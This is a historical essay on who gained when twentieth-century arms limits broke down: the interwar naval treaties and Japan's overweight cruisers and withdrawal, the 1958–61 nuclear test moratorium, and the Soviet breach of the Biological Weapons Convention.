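# Who gained when past arms limitation agreements broke down, and what it suggests for AI

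## Three arms agreements and how to judge who gained

An arms limitation agreement is a promise between states to hold a weapon below an agreed level, or to stop making or testing it. Several such agreements collapsed in different ways in the twentieth century. Japan left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s after giving the notice they required. The Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in nuclear testing in 1961 by announcing new tests. It also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly broke it. In each case one state moved first, but it is harder to judge whether that state gained by doing so.

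Whether a state gains by breaking a limit depends on how fast the others can build once they start, as well as on whether it catches them unprepared, which is the usual worry. Suppose one state begins a year before its rival. If the rival then builds twice as fast, it draws level two years after the first state began and is ahead from then on. If it builds only a quarter faster, it doesn't draw level until year five, so the first state keeps its lead for much longer. A treaty's rules on notice and inspection mostly affect the rival's delay in starting, while the rates of building depend mostly on industry and money.

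American and British leaders made a rough version of this calculation in January 1936, when Japan's delegates walked out of the last naval conference. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties, the leaders raised no alarm because they expected to win any arms race that followed.

### The naval treaties

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect in August 1923. It mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each new capital ship at 35,000 tons and its guns at 16 inches. It also capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American,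 British and Japanese limits give the treaty ratio of 5:5:3. All these figures are in tons of standard displacement, which includes a ship's crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but not its fuel or reserve boiler water.

The five powers also agreed to a building holiday, during which none of them could lay down a capital ship until November 1931, with a few exceptions that included two new British ships. They set separate limits on each navy's total aircraft carrier tonnage. They limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

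Article XIX, which restricted bases, mattered about as much as the tonnage limits. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to add fortifications or naval facilities in most of their Pacific island possessions. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore, which lies west of the line the treaty drew for British territory. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, had demanded the freeze to make up for Japan's smaller fleet. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, an American fleet that crossed the Pacific without forward bases would be weaker when it reached a battle than when it set out.

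The treaty provided few ways to check compliance. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and report the ship's displacement and main dimensions, but nobody had a right to inspect anything. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and a party that wanted to leave had to give two years' written notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so a state that left also freed its rivals on the same day.

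The London treaty of April 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930), extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and filled the gap on smaller ships. Its new fleet totals applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. Together the two treaties produced these limits, in tons of standard displacement:

| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US limit |
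|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Cruisers, guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers, smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

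Again the parties reported their own ships and nobody inspected them. An "escalator" clause let any of the three exceed its totals if an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other two could then build more in proportion. The treaty had no procedure for early withdrawal, and most of it expired on 31 December 1936.

Its successor was much weaker. The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) in March of that year, to run until the end of 1942. It set maximum sizes and gun calibres for each type of ship but no longer limited fleet totals. Instead, each party had to send the others its annual building programme and full particulars of each ship, then wait four months before laying the keel. Japan and Italy had not signed, which the American delegate Norman Davis acknowledged as a "regrettable but unavoidable" omission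 when he urged ratification in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936). The treaty provided for this by letting any party exceed the size limits, after three months of consultation, if a non-signatory did so.

### The nuclear test moratorium

A moratorium suspends an activity by declaration, without a binding treaty. The moratorium on nuclear testing was based on three governments' statements, which never quite matched.

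The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its tests, at the end of March 1958, but it said it might test again if the United States went ahead with a series the Americans had already announced. President Eisenhower mocked this condition in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958). In August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, all hurried through last tests in September and October, and the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

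The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the moratorium began. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) replied that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer, but that it would still hold off testing "for the time being". American participation had therefore become voluntary within about a week of the moratorium's start.

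The governments had no agreed way of checking compliance. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a system that a conference of scientists outlined in the summer of 1958. A network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Geneva talks then stalled over who would staff the posts and who could order an on-site inspection. In the meantime, each government relied on its own instruments. These allowed the US Atomic Energy Commission to announce the Soviet tests of November 1958 almost at once, but they were less reliable for small underground explosions.

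The two sides also had no agreed procedure for ending the moratorium. Eisenhower extended the one-year American offer by two months, to the end of 1959, over Defense Department objections reported by Time. On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume", as quoted in *Atom Tests* (1959) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Four months later, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced that the American moratorium would lapse on 31 December. After that, the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", though it would announce any resumption beforehand. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue in the meantime. From January 1960, the United States was therefore committed only to giving notice, while the Soviet Union was still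 pledged not to test unless the Western powers did.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The third agreement bans a whole class of weapon. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. States signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Britain had proposed the treaty, and its draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The treaty therefore had no inspectors, and because research stayed lawful, an outsider would also have had trouble telling the early stages of a weapons programme from permitted work.

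The convention has no end date. A party may leave on three months' notice if it cites "extraordinary events" and explains itself to the United Nations Security Council, according to a survey of treaty endings by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. No party has ever left, and there are now 189. The Soviet Union could thus have left lawfully much faster than Japan could. It stayed in and ran a large secret programme that its leaders had approved at the end of 1971, before they signed.

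### Four ways for a limit to fail

Some kinds of failure become known to the other parties much sooner than others, and those parties are not always free to respond. Calling every failure cheating would hide these differences.

The mildest kind of breakdown is small evasion, in which a party stays in the treaty, keeps most of its terms and exceeds a limit by a margin it hopes to hide or explain away. Several navies did this with warships heavier than their declared tonnage. The treaty continues to work, and the evader gains at most the amount by which it exceeds the limit.

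A state that withdraws lawfully must announce it in advance. Japan's notice gave the other naval powers two years to plan and ask their legislatures for money, and it released them from the same limits. Lawful withdrawal can still lead to a breakout, a rapid build-up past the old limit that begins before the others can respond, but the notice period is meant to make that difficult.

An informal pledge also releases everyone when it ends, but it may end without warning. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and by Burr and Montford's account the moratorium was over on 1 September.

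Secretly breaching a treaty that survives is different because it favours the state doing it. The other parties remain bound, and they have no reason to want release because they do not know of the breach. The breach can continue for as long as it stays secret. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme largely secret until the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention came into force.

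### Who was a violator?

A violator is a party that breaks a limit it is still bound by. The Soviet Union was plainly one under the Biological Weapons Convention, but Japan's exit fits the definition poorly. The American government received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which notice could still end the treaty in 1936. (Finke's appendix puts the notice at the end of a "24-year period", but the treaty was not yet thirteen years old.) *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* gives Japan's objection to the ratio system as its reason. The American reply, Hull's *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), expressed regret but accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty and that the limits would hold until the end of 1936. The 1930 treaty ran out on the same day and Japan never joined the 1936 one, so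 from January 1937 it had no naval limits left to violate. Drawing up plans before then was also lawful, since the treaties restricted the building and acquisition of ships, not their design. Whether Japan kept to the tonnage rules while they bound it is a question about evasion, which applies to other navies too.

The Soviet resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 is the disputed case. No treaty existed to violate. In a statement on the night of the announcement, the White House (1961) accused Moscow of "complete hypocrisy", but it referred to the "termination of the moratorium" and did not allege a breach of law. The United States had declared itself free to test twenty months earlier.

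Whether the Soviet Union was still bound by its promise of August 1959 depends on whether "the Western Powers" included France. France had never joined the moratorium, and its officials said in *French Bomb*, the day after the Soviet promise, that it did not bind them. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and continued testing into 1961. If France counted as one of the Western Powers, its tests freed the Soviet Union from the promise. Soviet allies used this argument. Czechoslovakia complained in a 1961 statement to the United Nations that the United States and Britain had negotiated in Geneva while doing nothing to stop their NATO ally. The complaint had some merit, because the United States had voted against a General Assembly resolution asking France to desist, as Eisenhower's staff noted in a *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959).

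The other reading seems more natural. A state can only "resume" tests it has conducted before, and in August 1959 that meant the United States and Britain, neither of which had tested since. The Soviet Union also waited a year and a half after the first French explosion before acting on it. On this reading Moscow broke its word, though it did not violate a treaty. It also bore the political blame that India had assigned in advance to any state that resumed testing, in a memorandum quoted in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations* (Stevenson, 1961).

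### What counts as a gain

A state can come out ahead in one respect and behind in another, so it helps to keep several tests apart.

The most direct way to judge who gained is to compare capabilities at the moment the limit fails. A state's head start is whatever it has gained over the others by the time they learn of the failure. That gain has to be measured from the parties' starting positions, which were not always equal. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan 210,000 fewer tons of capital ships than the United States, the equivalent of six battleships of the largest permitted size. If Japan had built all six and the United States had built none in response, Japan would only have reached parity.

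How long the difference lasts depends on the others' response time, the delay between their learning of the failure and their own build-up producing results. A compliant state, one that keeps within the limits while they are in force, can lawfully shorten this delay by maintaining designs, trained staff, shipyards or test sites. This readiness can matter more than when it learns of the failure. Eisenhower's promise to continue laboratory work during the moratorium provided only partial readiness, because resuming tests also requires a test site.

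A lead's value also depends on whether it can win a battle, force a concession or deter an attack before it disappears. Raw totals are a poor guide to this. A Japanese fleet sixty percent the size of the American one could be worth a good deal more than that ratio suggests if it fought near its own ports against ships that had crossed an ocean. A secret weapon can be worth less than the totals suggest, because a government cannot easily threaten anyone with something it denies having.

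A state's losses from leaving an agreement count against these gains. It spends money, forgoes other weapons, and frees its rivals from the agreement's limits. When the Washington Treaty lapsed, Japan lost the freeze on American bases in the Pacific, which it had bargained hard to get.

The last test, what would have happened without the agreement, is the hardest to apply. People who lived through the Pacific war gave opposite answers about the naval treaties. In the U.S. Naval Institute account, the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison held that the treaties left Guam and the Philippines defenceless and that the US Navy would have been readier for war without them. Many Japanese concluded after the defeat that Japan had prospered and grown relatively stronger under the limits. Morison assumed that Congress would have paid for a larger fleet, which is not clear. Congress had approved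 a huge expansion during the First World War, but by 1920, as Somogyi and Blanton (2022) describe in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, the country was in recession and voters had turned against a plan for more than fifty new first-line ships. Costlow goes further and argues that the 1922 limits followed the direction in which American, British and Japanese politics were already moving. To the extent that Costlow is right, the treaty deprived the United States of fewer battleships than Morison supposed. This argument applies less clearly to the promise not to fortify the islands, though a Congress unwilling to pay for ships might not have paid for bases either.

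## Warships built over the treaty limits, 1922–1936

Japan left the naval treaties lawfully, but since the 1920s it had been building ships heavier than they allowed. Italy also built overweight ships, and Germany did so after 1935. All three cheated mostly by building ships openly and declaring them lighter than they were, which worked because outsiders had no good way to weigh a warship.

### How to hide a thousand tons

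The way the treaty measured weight made cheating easier. American delegates had objected to counting fuel because their ships needed much more of it to cross the Pacific than, say, an Italian ship needed in the Mediterranean. Leaving fuel out made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that no ship ever had its treaty weight at sea, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) on the warship history site Naval Gazing.

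A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so an observer can estimate its weight from the hull's length, width, shape and draught (the depth of hull below the waterline). Length and width are hard to disguise, but draught changes with every load of fuel. The Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia, for instance, was about 180 metres long and 20.6 metres wide. If its hull filled about 70 percent of that rectangle at the waterline, an extra 2,600 tons or so would lower it by one metre. Gorizia was 1,700 tons over the limit, which would lower it by about 65 centimetres, but filling its fuel tanks added roughly 2,600 tons and lowered it by about a metre. An officer who saw the ship sitting low in the water could not tell whether the cause was illegal armour or a full load of oil.

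Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by reporting false draughts, and that beyond this the cheating became hard to miss. Japan's most overweight cruisers were close to that figure when new, and one class reached about 50 percent after the navy rebuilt it.

Navies could also gain tonnage by interpreting the rules generously. The Washington Treaty let them add 3,000 tons to existing capital ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. When the United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, it could not make good carriers within the 33,000-ton limit, so it decided that the 3,000-ton allowance covered them too. This interpretation was self-serving, but it was based on a clause of the treaty. The United States officially listed the ships at 33,000 tons, with a qualification, though they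 displaced 36,000.

### The overweight ships

The other navies had no such clause. The table compares their declared weights with the likely true ones, in tons of standard displacement unless noted.

| Ships | Declared | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: Zara class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% |
| Japan: Nachi and Atago class cruisers | 10,000 | about 13,000 | about 30% |
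| Japan: cruiser Mogami as completed | 8,500 | 11,169 (with some fuel) | at most 31% |
| Japan: Mogami class after rebuilding | 8,500 | just under 13,000 | about 50% |
| Germany: battleship Bismarck | 35,000 | about 41,000 | about 17% |

According to Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a study of American intelligence on Japan, Italy knowingly broke the weight limit with its four Zara-class cruisers, including Gorizia, to make them as powerful as possible. Only the 1922 limits on individual ships applied to Italy's cruisers. The extra weight went largely into armour. The Zaras had 150 millimetres on their sides, against 70 on the earlier Trento class, and thicker decks and turrets. Some of this protection came from using much less powerful engines, with 95,000 horsepower to the Trentos' 150,000. The Italian navy gave up some speed for armour, which it could have done without breaking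 the treaty.

Japan's cheating began with the Nachi and Atago classes, laid down in the 1920s. Hall (1982) writes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* that they were "reportedly" some 3,000 tons over their declared weight, so this figure is less certain than those for the Italian ships.

Japan's four Mogami-class cruisers are better documented. By 1930 Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers and could add only light ones, with guns of up to 6.1 inches. It declared the new ships at 8,500 tons each, a low figure that left more of the light cruiser allowance for other ships. The naval staff wanted almost everything a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser had. Navypedia, an online warship reference, lists the requirements as fifteen 6.1-inch guns, a speed of 37 knots and magazines that could withstand 8-inch shells. The staff also wanted turrets that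 a shipyard could quickly exchange for 8-inch ones if the treaties ended. The design had already reached 9,500 tons in 1931, even with a welded hull to save weight.

Some of the remaining excess was a mistake. Pyke writes that Mogami came out far heavier than the Japanese had intended, as well as heavier than they had announced. Every Japanese cruiser design between the wars exceeded its planned weight, including the small experimental cruiser Yubari, begun in 1922, which finished 419 tons over. Every navy struggled to fit a good cruiser into 10,000 tons, though Japan had the most trouble. Japan could still have reported the true figure when it found a ship overweight, but it kept to the false one.

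Germany was dishonest about the size of the battleship Bismarck when it designed and began the ship, but the finished ship's weight broke no limit that still applied. Under the Anglo-German agreement of 1935, Germany could build up to 35 percent of British naval strength if it observed the limits in the Washington and London treaties, which meant battleships of no more than 35,000 tons. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, told his architects to aim for 45,000 tons while Germany professed to keep to the limit. Bismarck came out at about 41,000 tons, with eight 15-inch guns, heavy armour and a speed of about 30 knots. Germany finished it in 1940, after Hitler had renounced the agreement and Britain, France and the United States had raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. By then, nearly all the battleships that other navies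 had designed to treaty size were overweight too.

The extra tonnage did not save Bismarck. On its only raid into the Atlantic, in May 1941, it blew up the old British battlecruiser Hood within eight minutes. Carrier aircraft then disabled its rudder (Naval Gazing, 2018), and the British sank it the next day.

### What the weight cost Japan

Japanese ships carried too many guns and torpedoes too high on hulls that were too light, and this became clear at sea before they faced an enemy. The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from its totals, so Japan built a class of small, heavily armed torpedo boats. *The Naval Race*, a newspaper article of November 1933, called them a "real mystery" and reported that they would displace 530 tons and reach about 40 knots. Four months later one of them, Tomozuru, ran into a storm while returning to Sasebo. It rolled to between 40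 and 45 degrees, capsized and floated bottom up. Investigators blamed the weather and the boat's poor stability, which they attributed to its being well over its designed weight.

Mogami began sea trials in March 1935 and nearly broke up. Welds failed, fuel tanks burst, plates buckled at the bow, and waves bent the hull enough that two turrets had trouble turning. That September a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet on exercise. Destroyers of the Fubuki class, which had been the most advanced in the world when Japan built them, rolled by as much as 70 degrees. The sea tore the bow off one of them, Yugiri, and damaged two Mogami-class cruisers.

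The navy then had to repair or alter ships throughout the fleet, except for its battleships and carriers. It replaced nearly all the welded joints in the Mogamis with rivets, which brought them to almost 13,000 tons. Pyke concludes that the staff's demands had required ships of this size from the start. By pretending to fit them into 8,500 tons, Japan violated the treaty badly and still missed much of the benefit, because its designers had not planned the ships around their final weight. A cruiser that actually weighed 10,000 tons might well have served Japan better in 1935.

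### Ships designed for conversion

Japan gained more for its effort from preparations that broke no rule than from building over the limits. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if aircraft could both take off from and land on it. A tender, a support ship for submarines or seaplanes, did not count if it had no flight deck, so in the 1930s Japan designed several fast tenders that it could later convert into carriers.

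Japan eventually converted five of these ships to carriers, all after the limits had expired. Zuiho was ready at the end of 1940, Shoho about a year later, around the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Ryuho in late 1942. Chitose and Chiyoda followed around the end of 1943. Each conversion took about a year, even though the ships had been designed for it.

Two more carriers began as passenger liners. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Japanese government gave the NYK shipping line a large subsidy to build two 24-knot ships with stronger main decks and more height between decks than merchant ships normally had. The line began building them in early 1939, when Japan was no longer party to any naval treaty. The navy took them over and completed them as the carriers Junyo and Hiyo in mid-1942.

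Two other preparations worked the same way. Under the 1930 treaty, Japan had turned the battleship Hiei into a training ship by removing most of its guns, its armour and some of its boilers. It put them back after leaving the treaties. It also gave the Mogami-class cruisers their 8-inch guns from 1939, when no treaty limit applied. The cruisers' overweight hulls had violated the treaty, but the plan to exchange their turrets was preparation for when the limits ended. The ships became capable heavy cruisers only after the navy had rebuilt and rearmed them.

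### What Britain and the United States knew

The treaties left the detection of violations to ordinary spying and observation. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection body. The powers relied on each other's good faith and on their naval attachés, the officers they posted to embassies. Their admiralties seem to have been content with this. The Americans complained mainly that foreign naval officers could not visit the Japanese-held Pacific islands.

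In the 1920s attachés could learn a good deal in Japan by asking. American officers toured the Sasebo navy yard, spoke to its workers and watched new destroyers being fitted out. Their last open visit was in February 1931. When they returned in 1936, they reported that the Japanese had given them "no information of any value". Japan had thus closed its yards, the Americans' best source of information, while it was building the Mogamis.

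Newspapers printed rumours where information was missing. *Mass Production*, a report of September 1933, repeated a London claim that Japan was secretly storing prefabricated submarines that its dockyards could weld together within days. This was a more exciting accusation than misreporting a cruiser's draught, and much easier for a government to dismiss.

The Americans had reasonable evidence about the Mogamis by April 1940, when their attaché in Tokyo reported that the ships now carried ten 8-inch guns and that Japan had planned the change from the beginning. Witnesses had seen the new guns on two of the ships. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it believed the ships could not bear the weight. The class's well-known failures in trials also made the false tonnage more believable, because a ship that nearly fell apart in a swell seemed lightly built enough to displace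 only 8,500 tons. In 1941 the naval writer William Puleston, a former head of US naval intelligence, still listed the class at 8,500 tons with 6-inch guns. The Americans worked out the true size only after photographing the wreck of Mikuma, one of the four ships, at the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

Britain discovered Gorizia's excess weight by luck. In August 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged the Italian cruiser's bow off Spain and forced it into the British base at Gibraltar. Dockyard staff there easily established that the ship was much heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared, according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. They reported this to their superiors, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Italy.

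Eden's reasons can only be inferred, but he had little to gain. A proven breach would have released Britain from the Washington Treaty's limits, but these had less than five months to run, and Italy had refused to sign the successor treaty. A public quarrel would also have worsened relations with Italy, whose navy lay across Britain's route to India. Britain had been similarly cautious earlier, when French and Italian building outgrew what it thought safe. It could have used the London treaty's escalator clause to build more ships, but Hall writes that it held back for fear of upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan.

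According to Weapons and Warfare, the British refused to believe that Germany meant its largest new ships, including Bismarck, to fight on the open ocean.

### Whether evasion changed the balance

Japan could have gained at most about 35,000 tons, or a sixth of its whole cruiser allowance. This estimate assumes that all eight ships of the Nachi and Atago classes were 3,000 tons overweight and that all four Mogamis were over by as much as the first. The extra tonnage would have raised Japan from 65 percent of the American cruiser allowance to 75 percent. Japanese planners had calculated at the Washington conference that they needed 70 percent of a rival's strength to win in their own waters, so on paper this was a real gain.

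In practice the excess tonnage was worth a good deal less. It gave Japan heavier cruisers but few if any additional ones, and some of the weight was structure or design error that was no use in combat. Hall finds that Japan built up to its limits in every class of smaller warship, while the United States stayed so far below its own that Japan had more cruisers in service during the London treaty. Congress could lawfully have corrected that by funding more ships, so American restraint did more for Japan's relative position than false tonnage did. Italy gained even less, about 6,000 tons across the four Zaras. Germany was so far behind that, by the Disarmament Agency's estimate, it would have needed many years to pass 35 percent of the British fleet even without an agreement.

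The limits also restrained navies that cheated. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that a cruiser declared at 10,000 tons but actually displacing 12,000 was a nuisance, but a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns would have been far worse, and no navy could have passed that off as a treaty ship.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study went further and concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. It also rejected the Nuremberg charge that Germany had built oversized capital ships. The study was wrong about the tonnage of individual ships, and Pyke could draw on detailed ship histories published only after 1968. The error affects another of the study's findings, that states broke the interwar treaties with the most inspection most often. The study attributed this to how the treaties were made, since the victors of the First World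 War had imposed the heavily inspected Versailles treaty on Germany, while the naval powers had negotiated theirs. That is probably part of the reason, but a treaty without inspectors will also tend to look well kept because violations are harder to detect.

Japan's greatest advantage in cruisers and destroyers came from its torpedoes, whose size and range the treaties did not limit. From the early 1920s it fitted new ships with 24-inch torpedoes, and in 1935 it introduced an oxygen-fuelled version that could travel up to 40 kilometres and left almost no wake. Crews could reload the tubes in three to five minutes. US naval intelligence did not acknowledge the 24-inch torpedo until April 1943, and Pyke estimates that it had undercounted by more than half the torpedoes Japan's lighter warships could fire in a battle.

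## Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties, 1934–1941

When Japan walked out of the last naval conference in 1936, its fleet had nearly reached the 70 percent of American strength that its admirals wanted, measured by total tonnage, because the United States had built less than the treaties allowed (Zimm 2009, *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*). But Japan's share was likely to fall as the Americans built up to their limits. The Japanese officers who supported the treaties had already lost control of the navy.

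### Why the admirals wanted 70 percent

The 70 percent figure went back to Japan's defence plan of 1907, as The Japan Society notes in a review of Sadao Asada's history of the Japanese and American navies. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American fleet would be only 43 percent stronger, compared with 67 percent stronger at the treaty ratio of 60 percent.

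American planners instead assumed that a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, as hulls fouled, repairs went undone and the enemy attacked along the way. A fleet fighting in the western Pacific would lose about 30 percent. If the United States started with 10 units of strength to Japan's 7, it would arrive with 7, matching Japan. If Japan had only 6, the Americans would be about 17 percent stronger. Zimm writes that they considered this margin barely adequate.

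The two navies thus agreed on what the ratios meant, and that is why no ratio could satisfy both. Vice-Admiral Kanji Kato, the leading Japanese opponent of the treaties, made this point, as Asada recounts in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). But both navies relied heavily on rough rules. Ten percentage points of the American capital ship limit came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships, and nobody knew whether a fleet would lose 20 percent or 40 percent of its fighting value crossing the Pacific.

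The Japanese navy tried to make up for the 60 percent ratio by training its crews hard and building better ships for their weight. It also planned to wear down the approaching American fleet with submarines and light forces before the main battle. Zimm writes that this plan never worked in Japanese war games, because the players could not find the American fleet quickly and precisely enough to concentrate against it. These failures made the ratio look more dangerous, and some officers called for Japan to leave the treaties.

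### The warnings of 1921 and 1930

At the Washington conference, two admirals named Kato argued over what American industrial strength implied for Japan. Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and chief delegate, had drawn up Japan's plan for eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, but he knew Japan could not afford it. In February 1919 he had told a parliamentary budget committee that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". By 1921 he believed that continuing the race would ruin the country financially, and that national defence essentially meant avoiding war with America through diplomacy. He accepted 60 percent in return for the freeze on Pacific bases.

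Kanji Kato, his chief naval adviser, agreed that the United States was far richer but thought this was why Japan needed more ships. A rich country could manage with a small fleet in peacetime because it could build more warships once a war began. A poor country had to have its fleet ready at the start and win a decisive battle early. This is a reasonable argument for a higher ratio within a treaty but a bad one for having no treaty, because the United States could then also use its wealth to build warships before the war.

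Tomosaburo Kato overruled his adviser Kanji Kato, who was seen in tears on the day Japan accepted the ratio, shouting that his war with America had begun. In February 1923, the army and navy staffs adopted a defence policy that treated a clash with the United States as inevitable. Asada sees Kanji Kato's influence in the policy. Tomosaburo Kato, already ill with cancer, consented to it reluctantly and died that August. The treaty also left many younger officers with a grievance. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and three of the officers who took part in the assassination plot of May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

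Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi repeated the warning in 1930, arguing that if Japan refused to compromise at the London conference, it would set off an arms race it could not win. The compromise gave Japan almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To make this easier to accept, the United States agreed not to finish the last of its heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72 percent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935 and a declining share after that.

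Hamaguchi needed the emperor's support to get the treaty signed. He then had to press it through the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, before Japan ratified it on 2 October 1930, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. About six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Kanji Kato lost the fight over the treaty but later drove its supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

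Arguing for restraint had become dangerous. Warrior Maven's *Japan's Monster WWII Battleships* reports that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who negotiated for Japan in the 1930s, feared being killed on his return if his team made concessions. The navy also campaigned for public support. In the 1920s it had left the public argument to friendly journalists, but *Return to great power competition*, a study of this campaign, finds that from mid-1933 it made its case in its own name.

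### From 70 percent to parity

By 1934 Japan had replaced its demand for 70 percent with a demand for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the British, American and Japanese navies. Kanji Kato had argued since the Washington conference that any sovereign nation was entitled to equality, and that 70 percent was therefore already a concession. Britain and the United States would not agree to a common limit. By the Americans' own rule, a fleet equal to Japan's when it left home would have 70 percent of Japan's strength when it reached Japanese waters. Both countries also had other oceans to protect.

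Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934. Its delegates left London on 15 January 1936, after six weeks of talks that nobody had much hope for. The admirals had ignored warnings from Japanese diplomats, and even from army generals, that leaving the treaties would make enemies and start a naval race. Zimm suggests that overweight ships gave Japan another reason to leave, since it would have found it increasingly hard to pass off its new designs as legal.

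The ratio of Japanese to American ships also gave Japan some reason to leave when it did. Japan's share of heavy cruisers was due to peak in 1935, and President Roosevelt had begun building the American fleet up to its treaty limits. If Japan had stayed, its ratio would probably have slipped from about 70 percent back towards 60. Leaving replaced that fairly predictable decline with a race in which no treaty limited American shipbuilding. Japan could gain from this only if its new ships were so much better than the American ones that numbers mattered less.

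### The Yamato class

The Japanese navy began designing battleships far above the treaty limits as soon as Japan had announced its withdrawal, which was lawful. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) traces the idea back to the London treaty of 1930. The resulting Yamato-class ships each displaced more than 60,000 tons, against the old limit of 35,000, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever mounted on a warship. Lengerer and Ahlberg, in *Capital ships of the Imperial Japanese Navy, 1868-1945*, describe the ships as an attempt to offset American numbers with quality.

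Japan was betting that the Panama Canal would keep the Americans from matching these ships. The United States moved its battleships between the Atlantic and the Pacific through the canal, so they had to be narrow enough for its locks. Warrior Maven reports that the Japanese navy thought the largest battleship that could fit would displace about 60,000 tons and could not carry such heavy guns. American experts put the practical limit much lower, at 38,000 to 40,000 tons, according to *Strong Cruisers*, a New Zealand newspaper report of February 1938. To match Yamato, the United States would have had to start a new design and accept a ship that could not use the canal, and Japan would have been ahead in the meantime.

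Secrecy could lengthen the delay, and Japan was good at it. In February 1936 a London newspaper claimed that Japan would secretly lay down the world's biggest battleships at the end of the year. British officials still believed that Japan could not afford a gigantic building programme, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. As late as 1942 American naval intelligence listed Yamato at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns, which made it seem similar to the battleships the Americans were building.

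The bet succeeded in a narrow sense, because the United States never completed a battleship as large as Yamato. But the ships took so long to build that Japan had little time to use its lead. On 1 December 1941, almost five years after the treaties expired, all four of Japan's new battleships were still under construction. Yamato entered service that month, and it is the only new ship in Zimm's count of the Japanese battle line for 1942. The Americans were building eight battleships. Including carriers, cruisers and destroyers, they had 82 surface warships under construction, compared with Japan's 21.

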